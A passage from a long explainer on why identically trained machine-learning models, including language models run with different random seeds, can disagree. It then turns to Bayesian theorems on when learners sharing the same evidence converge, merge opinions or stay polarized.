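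D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this as a general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. Models can also fail because the training data don't match the conditions of use, but in that case identically trained models should fail in the same way. The researchers therefore looked for differences between runs.

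Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads from person to person and D is the number of days an infected person stays infectious. Suppose the case counts show a growth rate of 0.2. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit perfectly, since 0.3 − 0.1 and 0.7 − 0.5 are both 0.2. But in this model the share of people infected at the peak is

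1 − (1 + ln R) / R, with R = β × D

The first pair gives R = 3 and a peak of about 30% of the population, while the second gives R = 1.4 and a peak of about 4.5%. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the starting value for D influenced which pair the program found, and some of the predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart. Later case counts would remove this difference, as would a medical study of how long patients stay infectious.

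The team also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the usual test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the usual test images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set that shows objects in varied settings. Copies of a larger model disagreed on only 6% and 25%, probably in part because they had all started from one pretrained network.

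The medical results are more mixed. Two copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease gave similarly reliable probabilities for the camera types in the training data, but not for a new type. Copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied in accuracy for particular skin types, but for most types the differences could have been sampling noise.

The strength of a stereotype can also depend on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and then trained each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The models did about equally well at this task. The researchers also measured how much closer each model placed each profession to "a woman" than to "a man", and correlated this with the share of women in that profession in US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although they had all learned from the same text.

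### What happens in language models

Experiments since 2025 have repeated pretraining itself, the more expensive part of the process. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing set of language models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

Broad agreement leaves room for differences in particular words. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that different runs gave to the next token. If one run gives probabilities P and another gives Q, a standard measure of the distance is

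Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum covers every possible next token x. The result is zero if the two runs make identical predictions. After an initial phase of nearly uniform predictions, the runs came together quickly, then moved sharply apart, and later slowly approached each other again. Larger models did so faster, and the smaller ones never did. So more training on the same data does not always bring runs together, as more tosses did for the coin learners.

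Fehlauer and colleagues also found that runs agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words, such as "the", than on rare words and words that carry content, as most names and technical terms do. This suggests that runs may differ more about little-known facts than about how to form a sentence, though the experiment measured word predictions, not the accuracy of factual answers.

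In grammar, models disagree mostly where they have learned less well. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three random seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. The seeds gave similar results in most combinations of phenomenon and configuration, and the few phenomena with larger gaps tended to have low accuracy overall.

Runs can also go through the same stage of learning to different degrees. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine runs of a model with 160 million weights, about one-eightieth the size of talkie. Three runs varied the overall seed, three varied only the data order, and three varied only the starting weights. In a test with a repeated name, accuracy averaged 27.7% at its lowest point in training, well below chance. It fell to 14.7% in one run but only to 36.3% in another. In all nine, replacing the second occurrence with a different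 name improved the result.

This variation also matters for research that compares training methods or training texts. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a model's later tuning with only the random seed changed. The variance between runs was about twice the variance researchers usually report, which comes from the limited number of test questions. Some differences the project had earlier attributed to its training methods were too small to distinguish from this noise. Researchers who train only one model on each of two texts may likewise mistake luck for an effect of the text.

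### When the difference affects a person

The bank's choice of model makes no difference to applicants 6 to 10, because all three models give them the same answer. For applicants 1 to 5, the decision depends on which model the bank chose. The models are equally accurate, so accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer one. Parikh points out that a bail decision or a recommended treatment can be arbitrary in the same way.

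Conflicting predictions affect some groups more than others. In a dataset on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found that models within one percentage point of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) studied models that output a risk instead of a yes or no. For rearrest in general, it found an ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. The results also changed with the accuracy measure used to decide which models counted as equally good, so an audit of one dataset with one measure may not identify the group most affected elsewhere.

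Sometimes two models work differently but make the same decisions. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together among a bank's customers. One model might use income and another rent, yet both could accept and reject exactly the same people. The reason given to a rejected applicant could still depend on which model the bank used, which was Breiman's original concern. The models could start to disagree if the bank later received applications from people with high incomes and low rents.

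Separate runs can also be similar internally. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found much the same large-scale structure in four runs of a small language model. But this similarity does not guarantee that the runs answer every question alike.

### What the remedies cost

Choosing the training run with the best score may improve accuracy very little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on one task and selected the 15% of runs that did best on one set of examples. On a second set, they were only 0.09% more accurate than average. Most of their lead came from the particular examples in the first set. The larger version of BERT was different, because its runs varied much more in true accuracy.

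Another remedy is to train the model many times and average the predictions or take a majority vote. In the bank's example, a vote among X, Y and Z is right about nine of the ten applicants, one more than any single model. But training and using three models takes about three times as much computation as one. According to D'Amour and colleagues, averaging over many runs also works well for detecting unfamiliar inputs and reducing confidence in the answers to them.

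A vote can't correct errors that most runs share. On average, McCoy's 100 copies got 19% of the swapped sentences right. A majority vote is right only when at least half the copies are, so it could have got at most twice that average, or 38%, right. The best single copy scored 66%. On passive sentences, neither a vote nor any single copy would have done well.

The bank could instead abstain whenever its models disagree. It would then be right about all five applicants it gave an answer for, but someone else would have to decide on the other five. In the ProPublica data, abstaining on every ambiguous case would leave 44% of people without a prediction. In the data on violent rearrest, African Americans would go without one about twice as often as white people. Marx and colleagues suggest giving the favourable prediction to people the models disagree about, though a bank that did this would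 make more bad loans.

Abstaining when models disagree also depends on finding the disagreements. The 1,100 models from the standard method showed an ambiguity of 10%, whereas an exhaustive search found 44%. A developer who compares only a few runs may conclude that a prediction is secure even though an equally accurate model would reverse it.

Further tests can reveal differences between models that the usual test misses. Testing on HANS showed which copies of BERT had learned some grammar, but researchers first had to write and label suitable examples. Testers also have to know in advance what to test for, and success on one test does not guarantee success on another. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear relation between how well copies of an image classifier handled one kind of image damage and how well they handled another.

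Extra criteria do not always single out one model either. On the ProPublica data, Marx and colleagues tried to choose among near-best models by how equal their accuracy was for African Americans and other groups. They still found 102 competing models within one percentage point of the best on this criterion. McCoy and colleagues propose reducing the number of conflicting rules that fit equally well, either through a stronger inductive bias or through training data that cover more kinds of sentence. A stronger bias would make the runs agree more often, but they would be right only if the bias suited the task.

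## When does more evidence bring learners to the same true answer?

Bayesian learners that see the same growing evidence come to agree on the true hypothesis if the list of hypotheses is finite, each learner starts by giving the true one a nonzero probability, and the hypotheses predict different data. Similar theorems cover infinite lists under stricter conditions. All of these theorems assume that learners follow Bayes' rule exactly, so they don't cover neural networks, which can learn from the same examples and still give opposite answers.

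### Seventy heads in a hundred tosses

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.7 or 0.5. A head is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as probable if the chance is 0.7, and a tail is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as probable. After 70 heads and 30 tails, we multiply these factors to get the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable one hypothesis makes the data than the other does:

1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰ ≈ 3,700

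Bayes' rule multiplies a learner's odds by this ratio. A learner that gave the 0.7 coin a prior of 1% starts with odds of 1 to 99 and ends with odds of about 3,700 to 99, which is a probability of 97%. The table shows the results for learners with other priors, and how a second batch with the same share of heads would change them.

| Prior for the 0.7 coin | After 70 heads in 100 tosses | After 140 heads in 200 tosses |
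|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.4% | 93% |
| 1% | 97% | 99.999% |
| 50% | 99.97% | more than 99.999% |

A hundred tosses leave the most sceptical learner far from the others, but two hundred bring it most of the way.

An unlucky set of tosses can still mislead all the learners. If 100 tosses give 60 heads or fewer, the ratio falls below 1 and the evidence favours the fair coin. When the coin's chance of heads is 0.7, this happens in about 2% of batches of 100. With 1,000 tosses, the chance that the evidence favours the wrong coin is less than one in a billion, because the share of heads is then very unlikely to stray far from 0.7.

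The American statistician Leonard Savage proved a general version of this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, restates his result. A finite group of learners considers a finite list of hypotheses, and no learner gives any of them a probability of 0 or 1. They all see the same random sample, and as it grows, the probability that every learner's belief concentrates on the true hypothesis approaches 1. The hypotheses have to predict different data, since otherwise the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and the odds never change.

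Savage offered the result as a partial answer to statisticians who thought Bayesian methods were too subjective for science. He argued that people with different personal priors can still come to agree on the truth if they see the same evidence.

### The order of the data

The order of the tosses changes what a Bayesian learner believes along the way but not its final belief. Suppose the learner with the 1% prior sees all 30 tails first. Its odds for the 0.7 coin fall to about one in 450 million, and the 70 heads then raise the probability it gives that coin to 97%. If the heads come first, its odds rise to about 170 million to one, and the tails then lower the probability to the same 97%.

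The order in which a Bayesian learner receives evidence doesn't affect its final belief, because Bayes' rule depends only on what the evidence is, and "E₁ and E₂" is the same evidence as "E₂ and E₁". This holds even for hypotheses about order, such as the hypothesis that a coin alternates between heads and tails. Heads-tails-heads and heads-heads-tails are then different evidence, but the learner ends with the same belief whether it learns the result of the third toss first or learns the results in sequence.

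The spam filters in the earlier example behaved differently because they changed their weights only after a mistake, and whether a message caused a mistake depended on the messages before it. A Bayesian learner also needs exact arithmetic. If a program rounded one in 450 million down to zero, the 70 heads could not raise it again. Its early conclusions also must not affect which data it gets later, as they did for the learner that stopped betting.

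### Convergence with probability 1

Savage's result does not cover questions with infinitely many possible answers, or questions about an entire endless sequence of tosses, such as whether the long-run share of heads is exactly one half. A theorem that the French mathematician Paul Lévy published in 1937, often called Lévy's zero-one law, covers many of these. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, explains it with a coin tossed forever. For any proposition A about the sequence of results, with probability 1, the learner's probability for A approaches 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false.

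The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian learner can't expect its probability for a hypothesis to rise or fall on average. Suppose it gives the 0.7 coin and the fair coin equal priors. It then expects heads with probability 0.6. Its probability for the 0.7 coin will rise to 0.583 after heads or fall to 0.375 after tails, and the average, 0.6 × 0.583 + 0.4 × 0.375, is the original 0.5. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The American mathematician Joseph Doob showed that a martingale that always stays between 0 and 1 settles at some limit, with probability 1.

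The limit is the truth because a claim about a finite number of tosses can closely approximate A. For a fair coin, the claim that the long-run share of heads is one half nearly always agrees with the claim that the share in the first n tosses is close to one half. If n is large enough, the learner gives only a tiny probability to the two claims disagreeing. After n tosses it will know whether the finite claim is true, so it expects to be nearly certain and correct about A by then.

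A result that holds "with probability 1" can still have exceptions, because an event with probability zero can be possible. For example, a fair coin could land heads forever. The probability of n heads in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so an endless run of heads has probability zero. Every other endless sequence of heads and tails also has probability zero, but one of these sequences has to occur.

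It also matters whose probability this is. In Lévy's theorem it is the learner's own prior, P:

P( P(A | first n tosses) approaches the truth about A ) = 1

The inner P gives the learner's forecasts, and the outer P gives the probability the learner assigns to those forecasts succeeding. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes a learner that starts out certain that a coin has a one-third chance of heads. It is sure it will be right, but it is right only if the coin has exactly that bias. Lévy's theorem therefore shows that a learner expects to succeed, which is weaker than showing that it will.

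For coins, we can get a stronger result by calculating the probability of convergence from the true chances instead of the learner's prior. Belot reports a theorem that the statistician David Freedman published in 1963 for processes with a finite number of possible outcomes, such as tossing a coin or rolling a die. If a learner's prior gives some probability to every small region around the true chances, the learner converges on them with probability 1 according to those chances. A uniform prior meets this condition for every coin, so the success of learners A and B does not depend on the probability they assign to it.

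Freedman also showed that when a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, a learner can give some probability to every region around the true chances and still become more and more certain of the wrong ones. Some priors lead to the true chances whatever they are, but spreading probability over all the possibilities doesn't guarantee that a prior will do so.

### When opinions merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the standard theorem on the merging of opinions. They measured the disagreement between two learners, with priors P₁ and P₂, by the largest difference between their probabilities for any event E:

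ρ = the largest value of | P₁(E | data) − P₂(E | data) |

The events include everything that might happen in the rest of the sequence, so a small ρ means the learners agree about the distant future as well as the next toss. If the learners agree at the start about which events have probability zero, and see the same data, both give probability 1 to ρ approaching zero.

The theorem also requires countable additivity, a standard axiom of probability. It says that if no two events in an infinite list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. For example, when a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, the first head could come on the first toss, the second, the third and so on, so the probability that a head ever comes up is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

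Learner A has a uniform prior, and learner C has a strong prior that coins are fair. They meet the conditions, so their opinions merge. Another learner, D, is certain that the coin is exactly fair. D gives probability 1 to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly one half, while A gives it probability 0. If the coin really is fair, A's forecast for the next toss approaches D's forecast of 0.5. But their probabilities for the long-run event stay at 0 and 1, and ρ stays at 1.

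Cisewski and colleagues adapt a remedy from the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which each learner gives some weight to the others' opinions. Suppose A gives 1% to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 99% evenly as before, while D gives 1% to A's original opinion. They now agree about which events have probability zero. If 500 of 1,000 tosses land heads, A's probability that the coin is exactly fair rises from 1% to about 20%. If 500,000 of a million do, it rises to about 89%. The theorem guarantees that the two learners' opinions merge, but not that they merge quickly.

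The second learner in the theorem can also stand for the process that produces the data, as Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) describe in *Merging and Testing Opinions*. The learner's forecasts then eventually become accurate if every event the learner gives probability zero also has probability zero under the true process. They show that this condition is very nearly necessary for merging. The condition fails when the truth lies outside the learner's hypothesis space.

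This is a strict standard, and even A fails it for a coin whose chance of heads is exactly 0.6. A gives probability zero to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.6, but the true probability of that event is 1. By Freedman's theorem, A's estimate still approaches 0.6, even though its probabilities never match the true ones for every event.

In larger groups, any two learners may merge although the group as a whole never does. C's prior is equivalent to 50 imaginary heads and 50 imaginary tails. An endless series of other learners could have 500 of each, 5,000 of each, and so on. Any two of them eventually merge. But after 1,000 real tosses with 600 heads, the learner with 500,000 of each still estimates 0.5001, and after any number of real tosses, there is a learner further along the series whose estimate has barely changed. Cisewski and colleagues describe 1990 results by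 Schervish and Seidenfeld in which the guarantee of merging weakens, and finally disappears, as the range of opinions in the group grows.

### One prior and different private data

So far the learners have seen the same data. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two learners that share a prior but have different private data. He proved that if their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each learner knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

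After learners A and B each see ten tosses of the same coin, A gives the next toss a 0.75 probability of heads and B gives it 0.33. If they exchange these numbers, and both know that the other has a uniform prior and saw ten tosses, each can work out the other's data. A's 0.75 is 9/12, so A must have seen 8 heads, and B's 0.33 is 4/12, so B must have seen 3. Both then reach the estimate they would get by pooling their tosses, about 0.55. If B did not know how many tosses A had seen, 0.75 could also mean 2 heads in 2 tosses or 74 in 98, and B could not tell how much weight to give it.

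Learners can know each other's probabilities without having common knowledge of them. In an example based on one of Aumann's, someone draws a card at random from four, numbered 1 to 4, and asks two learners for the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. The first learner knows only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and the second knows only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, the first answers 1/2 and the second answers 1/3.

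The two learners disagree even though each can work out the other's answer in advance. Their answers are not common knowledge, because the learner that answers 1/3 thinks the card might be the 3, and if it were, the other learner could not be sure of hearing 1/3. If they speak in turn, the answer of 1/3 reveals to everyone that the card is not the 4. If the card were the 3, the other learner would now know the answer was no, but it repeats 1/2. Its partner concludes that the card is not the 3 and also moves to 1/2.

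The proof averages the event's probability over all the situations that the learners' common knowledge leaves open. If the first learner would answer p whatever it had privately seen in those situations, that average is p. Likewise, if the second learner would always answer q, the average is q. Because the learners share a prior, these are the same average, so p = q.

Agreement of this kind can leave both learners knowing less than they could. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, each learner sees a different one, and both want to know whether the coins match. Whether a learner sees heads or tails, it gives a match a probability of 1/2. Each knows that the other will answer 1/2 whatever it saw, so their answers are common knowledge, and they agree as Aumann's theorem requires. But they learn nothing by exchanging these answers, however often they do it. If they told each other what they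 had seen, they would know whether the coins matched.

Aumann's theorem also assumes a common prior. Two learners with different priors can know all of each other's evidence and reasoning and still disagree.

### Is a Bayesian learner too sure of success?

Lévy's theorem implies that a Bayesian learner gives probability zero to failing in the long run, even on problems that seem designed to defeat it. Belot considers this a fault in Bayesianism as an account of rationality and calls it "orgulity", an old word for pride. He accepts that learners can find the bias of a coin. In his harder problem, the learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must decide whether it is eventually constant, meaning that every digit is the same from some point on. No finite number of digits can settle this, because any beginning could continue either way.

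A learner is open-minded if, whatever digits it has seen so far, some further digits would raise its probability for "eventually constant" to at least one half and others would lower it below one half. We can build a sequence that defeats any such learner, much as Putnam did for computer programs. We add digits that raise the probability to at least one half, then digits that lower it below one half, and repeat this forever, so the learner never settles on whether the sequence is eventually constant.

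By one mathematical standard, such a learner fails on most sequences. The standard uses a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence by as many digits as they like. Mathematicians call a set of sequences topologically large if the second player can always make the finished sequence fall in that set, whatever the first player does. The set of sequences on which the learner fails is large in this sense, because on each turn the second player can add digits that push the learner's probability up to one half and then below it. Yet the learner gives this whole set a probability of zero.

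Belot objects that a Bayesian learner is not allowed to admit that it might fail at this task. He doesn't object to the failure itself, since other methods fail too. Changing the prior doesn't help much, because every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. He also doesn't think we should simply forbid open-minded priors. If a physical system is probably chaotic but might be periodic, he sees no reason why a rational observer must think that some finite record could settle the question for good.

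Cisewski and colleagues reply that topological size is a poor guide to what a learner should believe. In the same game, the second player could add enough heads to bring the overall share of heads close to 1, then enough tails to bring it close to 0. Sequences whose share of heads keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 are therefore topologically large, and those whose share settles at one half are topologically small. If learners had to give every topologically small set a probability of zero, they would be certain that the share of heads would never settle, which is an immodest opinion to hold about a coin.

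This reply may answer a stronger claim than Belot needs. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, read him as asking only that learners be allowed, in some circumstances, to give a topologically large set of failures a probability above zero. The fair coin example doesn't count against that weaker claim. Their reading fits Belot's own conclusion that the theorems forbid a reasonable modesty.

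Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, accepts the request and gives up countable additivity. Bruno de Finetti had already questioned this axiom with a lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. If the lottery is fair, all tickets have the same probability, so their total is infinite if that probability is above zero and zero if it is zero. Countable additivity requires a total of 1, so it rules out such a lottery. Without the axiom, every ticket can have probability zero even though one is certain to win.

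Elga uses a similar freedom to describe a strange coin. Either any finite number of tosses looks as if the coin has a 10% chance of heads, but the long-run share of heads is 90%, or the two figures are swapped. A learner with this model who sees about 10% heads becomes nearly certain that the long-run share is 90%. If the share stays at 10% forever, the learner has converged on a falsehood, and Elga argues that the learner can give this outcome a positive probability.

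Cisewski and colleagues dispute the example. The learner is certain at every stage that the coin's behaviour has yet to change, so it never expects to see the data that would mislead it. They conclude that the learner is as confident as ever. In their own variant, finite runs always look like fair tosses, but the long-run share is either one-tenth or nine-tenths. The learner's probability for each stays at one half whatever it sees. They accept that convergence fails here but consider the learner unreasonable, because it knows in advance that it can learn nothing about the question from any data.

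Nielsen and Stewart defend Elga's approach with a more general result. Without countable additivity, we can extend any set of probabilities for finite runs of data, such as those of a fair coin, to endless sequences so that every topologically large set gets a probability of 1. The learner then makes the same forecasts as before about any finite number of tosses, but it is never certain of avoiding a topologically large set of failures. However, the general guarantee of merging no longer holds. Pomatto and colleagues show that without countable additivity, learners with compatible initial opinions can go on disagreeing for ever.

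Huttegger tries to allow for modesty without giving up the standard axioms. In a 2015 reply, he treated hypotheses as the same if no finite amount of data could distinguish them, which removes Belot's problem by denying that such differences have any empirical meaning. His 2022 paper instead adds infinitely small and infinitely large numbers to the theory. A learner can then give failure more than an infinitely small probability, but only for hypotheses that finite evidence can't approximate.

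The dispute concerns how confident a learner should be about questions that no finite amount of data could settle. It does not affect the results about coins, dice and finite lists of hypotheses. Nielsen and Stewart defend Belot's argument against misreadings, but they think it still lacks an explanation of why confidence should ever depend on topological size.

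## Why can learners disagree for ever about the same evidence?

Learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly can still disagree for ever about the same evidence if their rival answers predict the same data, or if they interpret the data differently. They can also settle on different answers if none of their hypotheses is true.

### Evidence that fits both answers

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a wall, and a screen displays heads or tails. The screen is either always right or always wrong. One learner is 90% sure that it is always right, and another is 90% sure that it is always wrong. Before the toss, both give heads a probability of 50%. When the screen shows heads, the first learner's probability for heads rises to 90% and the second learner's falls to 10%. The arithmetic comes from a more abstract example in Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian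 Setting*.

More tosses don't help, because a correct screen and a reversed one would both show heads about half the time. The learners will disagree about the result of every toss.

A question is identifiable if different answers to it would produce different data, so that enough data can distinguish them. Whether the screen is reversed is not identifiable from the screen alone, but one look behind the wall would settle it. If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything the learner can observe, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and the learner's odds between them never change. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) generalizes this to finite lists of hypotheses. With endless data, a learner rules out every hypothesis that predicts different data from the true one, and the remaining hypotheses keep their original odds relative to one another.

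Questions about cause and effect often have this problem. Suppose a survey asks people whether they exercise and whether they sleep well:

| | Sleeps well | Sleeps badly |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 30% | 10% |
| Doesn't exercise | 20% | 40% |

Suppose one hypothesis is that exercise causes good sleep. It says that 40% of people exercise, and that 75% of those who exercise sleep well, compared with a third of those who don't. A second hypothesis is that good sleep gives people the energy to exercise. It says that 50% of people sleep well, and that 60% of those who sleep well exercise, compared with 20% of everyone else. Both hypotheses give exactly the same probabilities for the four combinations of exercise and sleep, so survey answers can't favor either one. If one learner starts with 80% for the first hypothesis and another starts with 20%, they will still be at 80% and 20% after a million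 more answers.

Researchers could distinguish between the hypotheses by making a random group of people exercise. If the first hypothesis is right, 75% of them would sleep well, whereas the share would stay at 50% if the second is right.

The two learners make identical forecasts about future survey answers and disagree only about a question those answers don't settle. This does not contradict the theorem on merging of opinions, which concerns events in the data.

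### Doubt about what the evidence means

In the exercise example, each hypothesis comes with exact predictions, but learners are often unsure what a hypothesis predicts. If inspectors find radioactive residue at three sites in a country, they may conclude that it has a secret weapons programme. If they find it everywhere, they will start to suspect their instruments. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) use this example in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* to argue that learners have to work out what the evidence means while they use it.

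In their simplest model, a question has two possible answers, A and B, and two learners see the same endless series of reports, each of which says "a" or "b". Neither learner knows exactly how common "a" reports would be under each answer, so each spreads its probability over all the possible shares. Let f_A(r) be the density a learner gives to the share r if A is true, which measures how likely it considers shares close to r. Let f_B(r) be the same for B. Once the series is long enough to reveal r, the learner's odds are

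odds of A over B = prior odds of A over B × f_A(r) / f_B(r)

Suppose both learners start with even odds on A and B, and 60% of the reports are "a". The first learner considers this share three times as likely if A is true as if B is, so it ends with odds of 3 to 1 for A, a probability of 75%. The second considers it three times as likely if B is true, so it ends with a probability of 25% for A. More reports would only measure the 60% more precisely, and both learners already accept that figure, so they stay at 75% and 25% for ever.

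In the earlier example, where a coin's chance of heads was either 0.7 or 0.5, the likelihood ratio grew without limit because each hypothesis specified the chance exactly. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Suppose a learner is certain that "a" reports make up 70% of the total if A is true and 30% if B is true. If the share stays at 60% for a million reports, neither prediction is credible. Yet the learner becomes ever more certain of A, because it attributes the ten-point shortfall from 70% to chance and never questions the two percentages it assumed.

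Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a little uncertainty about the reports can cause a lot of disagreement. To put numbers on their example, suppose learner 1 is 99% sure that about 70% of the reports will be correct, give or take half a percentage point. Learner 2 is equally sure that the figure is about 72%, with the same margin. Each spreads its remaining 1% evenly over all possible percentages. Learner 1 starts by giving A a probability of 33%, and learner 2 starts at 67%. The table shows the probabilities they end up giving to A.

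| Final share of "a" reports | Learner 1 | Learner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | nearly 100% | 67% |
| 72% | 33% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | nearly 0% | 67% |
| 28% | 33% | nearly 0% |
| Far from all of these | 33% | 67% |

When the share falls within a learner's narrow range, that learner becomes almost certain of the answer. Otherwise, it concludes that the reports are uninformative and returns to its prior. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one learner always returns to its prior, and the two end up at least about 33 percentage points apart. Both can foresee this, and each is 99% sure that it will learn the truth and the other will not.

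For a long time, the learners may seem to agree. After a few hundred reports, nobody can tell a share of 70% from one of 72%, so both learners become confident of the same answer. After a hundred thousand reports, learner 2 can tell that the share is 70%, which it did not expect, and it goes back to 67%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that agreement in this middle period can last as long as we like if the initial uncertainty is small enough. They also prove that in any model with exact predictions, we can create lasting disagreement by adding a suitable form of uncertainty, however small, even if the learners originally expected the same shares.

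Only some kinds of small uncertainty have this effect. In a smoother version of the example, it depends on how quickly a learner's density falls with distance from the share it expects. Suppose learner 1 expects 55% of the reports to be correct and learner 2 expects 65%. A is true, and 55% of the reports are "a", as learner 1 expected. That share is 10 points from what learner 2 expected under A (65%) and 20 points from what it expected under B (35%).

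If learner 2's density has a polynomial tail, it falls as a power of the distance. If it falls with the square of the distance, for example, a miss of 20 points is a quarter as likely as a miss of 10, however small the learner's overall uncertainty is. Starting from even odds, learner 2 therefore stops at 4 to 1, or 80% for A, while learner 1 is nearly certain.

With an exponential tail, the density halves with every fixed step. If it halves with every percentage point, a miss of 10 points is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as a miss of 20. If the learner is twice as sure of its expected share, so that the density halves with every half-point, the ratio rises to about a million. The disagreement therefore vanishes as the uncertainty shrinks. The tails of the normal distribution, or bell curve, fall even faster.

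According to Acemoglu and colleagues, polynomial tails often arise when a learner is unsure how spread out the possible values are. Lasting disagreement is therefore most likely among learners that are uncertain about their own models. In this smoother version, the disagreement also depends on how much the learners' expectations differ, and it would disappear if both expected the same share.

### When shared evidence drives learners apart

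Evidence can also increase disagreement. In a 1979 experiment, which Nielsen and Stewart discuss, people with opposing views on whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies. Both sides became more convinced of their original view. Some psychologists considered this clearly irrational.

Nielsen and Stewart show that Bayes' rule allows learners to disagree for ever about the same evidence. Evidence pushes two learners apart on a claim if the more confident one considers the evidence more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and the other considers it less likely. In their example, two forecasters assess an election with two candidates from each of two parties. The first forecaster gives party 1's candidates 2 and 3 chances in 12 of winning, and party 2's candidates 4 and 3. The second gives party 1's candidates 6 and 1, and party 2's 3 and 2. Both then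 learn that each party's first candidate has won its primary. The first forecaster's probability that party 1 will win the election falls from 5/12 (42%) to 2/6 (33%), because party 1 has chosen the candidate this forecaster considers weaker. The second forecaster's probability rises from 7/12 (58%) to 6/9 (67%).

The election result will end this disagreement, but Nielsen and Stewart also study learners whose evidence never ends. They ask what happens if the learners only partly meet the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. These learners agree about which events have probability zero when the events depend on a finite series of observations, but disagree about some events that depend on the whole infinite series.

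Learner D is certain that a coin is exactly fair. A second learner gives this a probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly over all possible chances of heads. If the coin is fair, the second learner becomes convinced of this, and their opinions merge. If it isn't, the second learner becomes certain that the long-run share of heads differs from one half, while D remains certain that it is one half. The largest difference between their probabilities for any event then approaches 1, the maximum. Before any tosses, the second learner gives a 99% probability to this lasting disagreement, while D is certain that their opinions will merge.

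Nielsen and Stewart prove that this pattern is general and call it the consensus-or-polarization law. We can split any learner's prior P into two parts,

P = δ × Pᵃ + (1 − δ) × Pˢ

where Pᵃ gives probability zero to everything that the other learner gives probability zero, and Pˢ is certain of something that the other learner gives probability zero. As the two learners share ever more evidence, the first gives probability δ to their opinions merging and 1 − δ to maximal disagreement. It gives no probability to any outcome in between, such as a gap that settles at 0.6.

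They also argue that rationality does not require learners to agree in advance about which events have probability zero. Two learners fail this condition if one gives an event a probability of one in a million and the other gives it zero, although their opinions are very close. Two learners that give it 1% and 99% can satisfy the condition. Learners may also be unable to avoid extreme probabilities. For example, every endless sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero.

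Danenberg asks which kinds of polarization Bayes' rule permits. If a question has only two answers and both learners agree on what each answer predicts, they multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction. With several political issues, however, they can move apart on all of them. Suppose two learners want to know whether a liberal or a conservative policy is best on the economy, and likewise on immigration. They start with these probabilities:

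| Best policies | Learner L | Learner H |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Liberal on the economy only | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Liberal on immigration only | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Both then learn that the best policies are either liberal on both issues or conservative on both. L's probability that the liberal policy is best rises from 62.5% to 75% on each issue, while H's falls from 37.5% to 25%. The evidence linked the two issues but favoured neither side. If the learners can never get evidence of more than this link, the gap between them will remain for ever.

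But the two learners don't move in opposite directions on every question. Both raise their probability that the conservative policies are best on both issues, L from 1/8 to 1/4 and H from 3/8 to 3/4. Danenberg proves that endless shared evidence can't push learners in opposite directions on each issue separately and also on every combined question like this one. If surveys found lasting polarization on all of these questions, it would be harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule.

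The philosopher Kevin Dorst has raised a different problem, which is that people can often predict how their political opinions will change. Bayesian learners can't do this, because they never expect their probability for a claim to rise or fall on average, as in the proof of Lévy's theorem. L and H meet this condition, since they could also have learned that the best policies were on opposite sides, which would have moved both to 50% on each issue.

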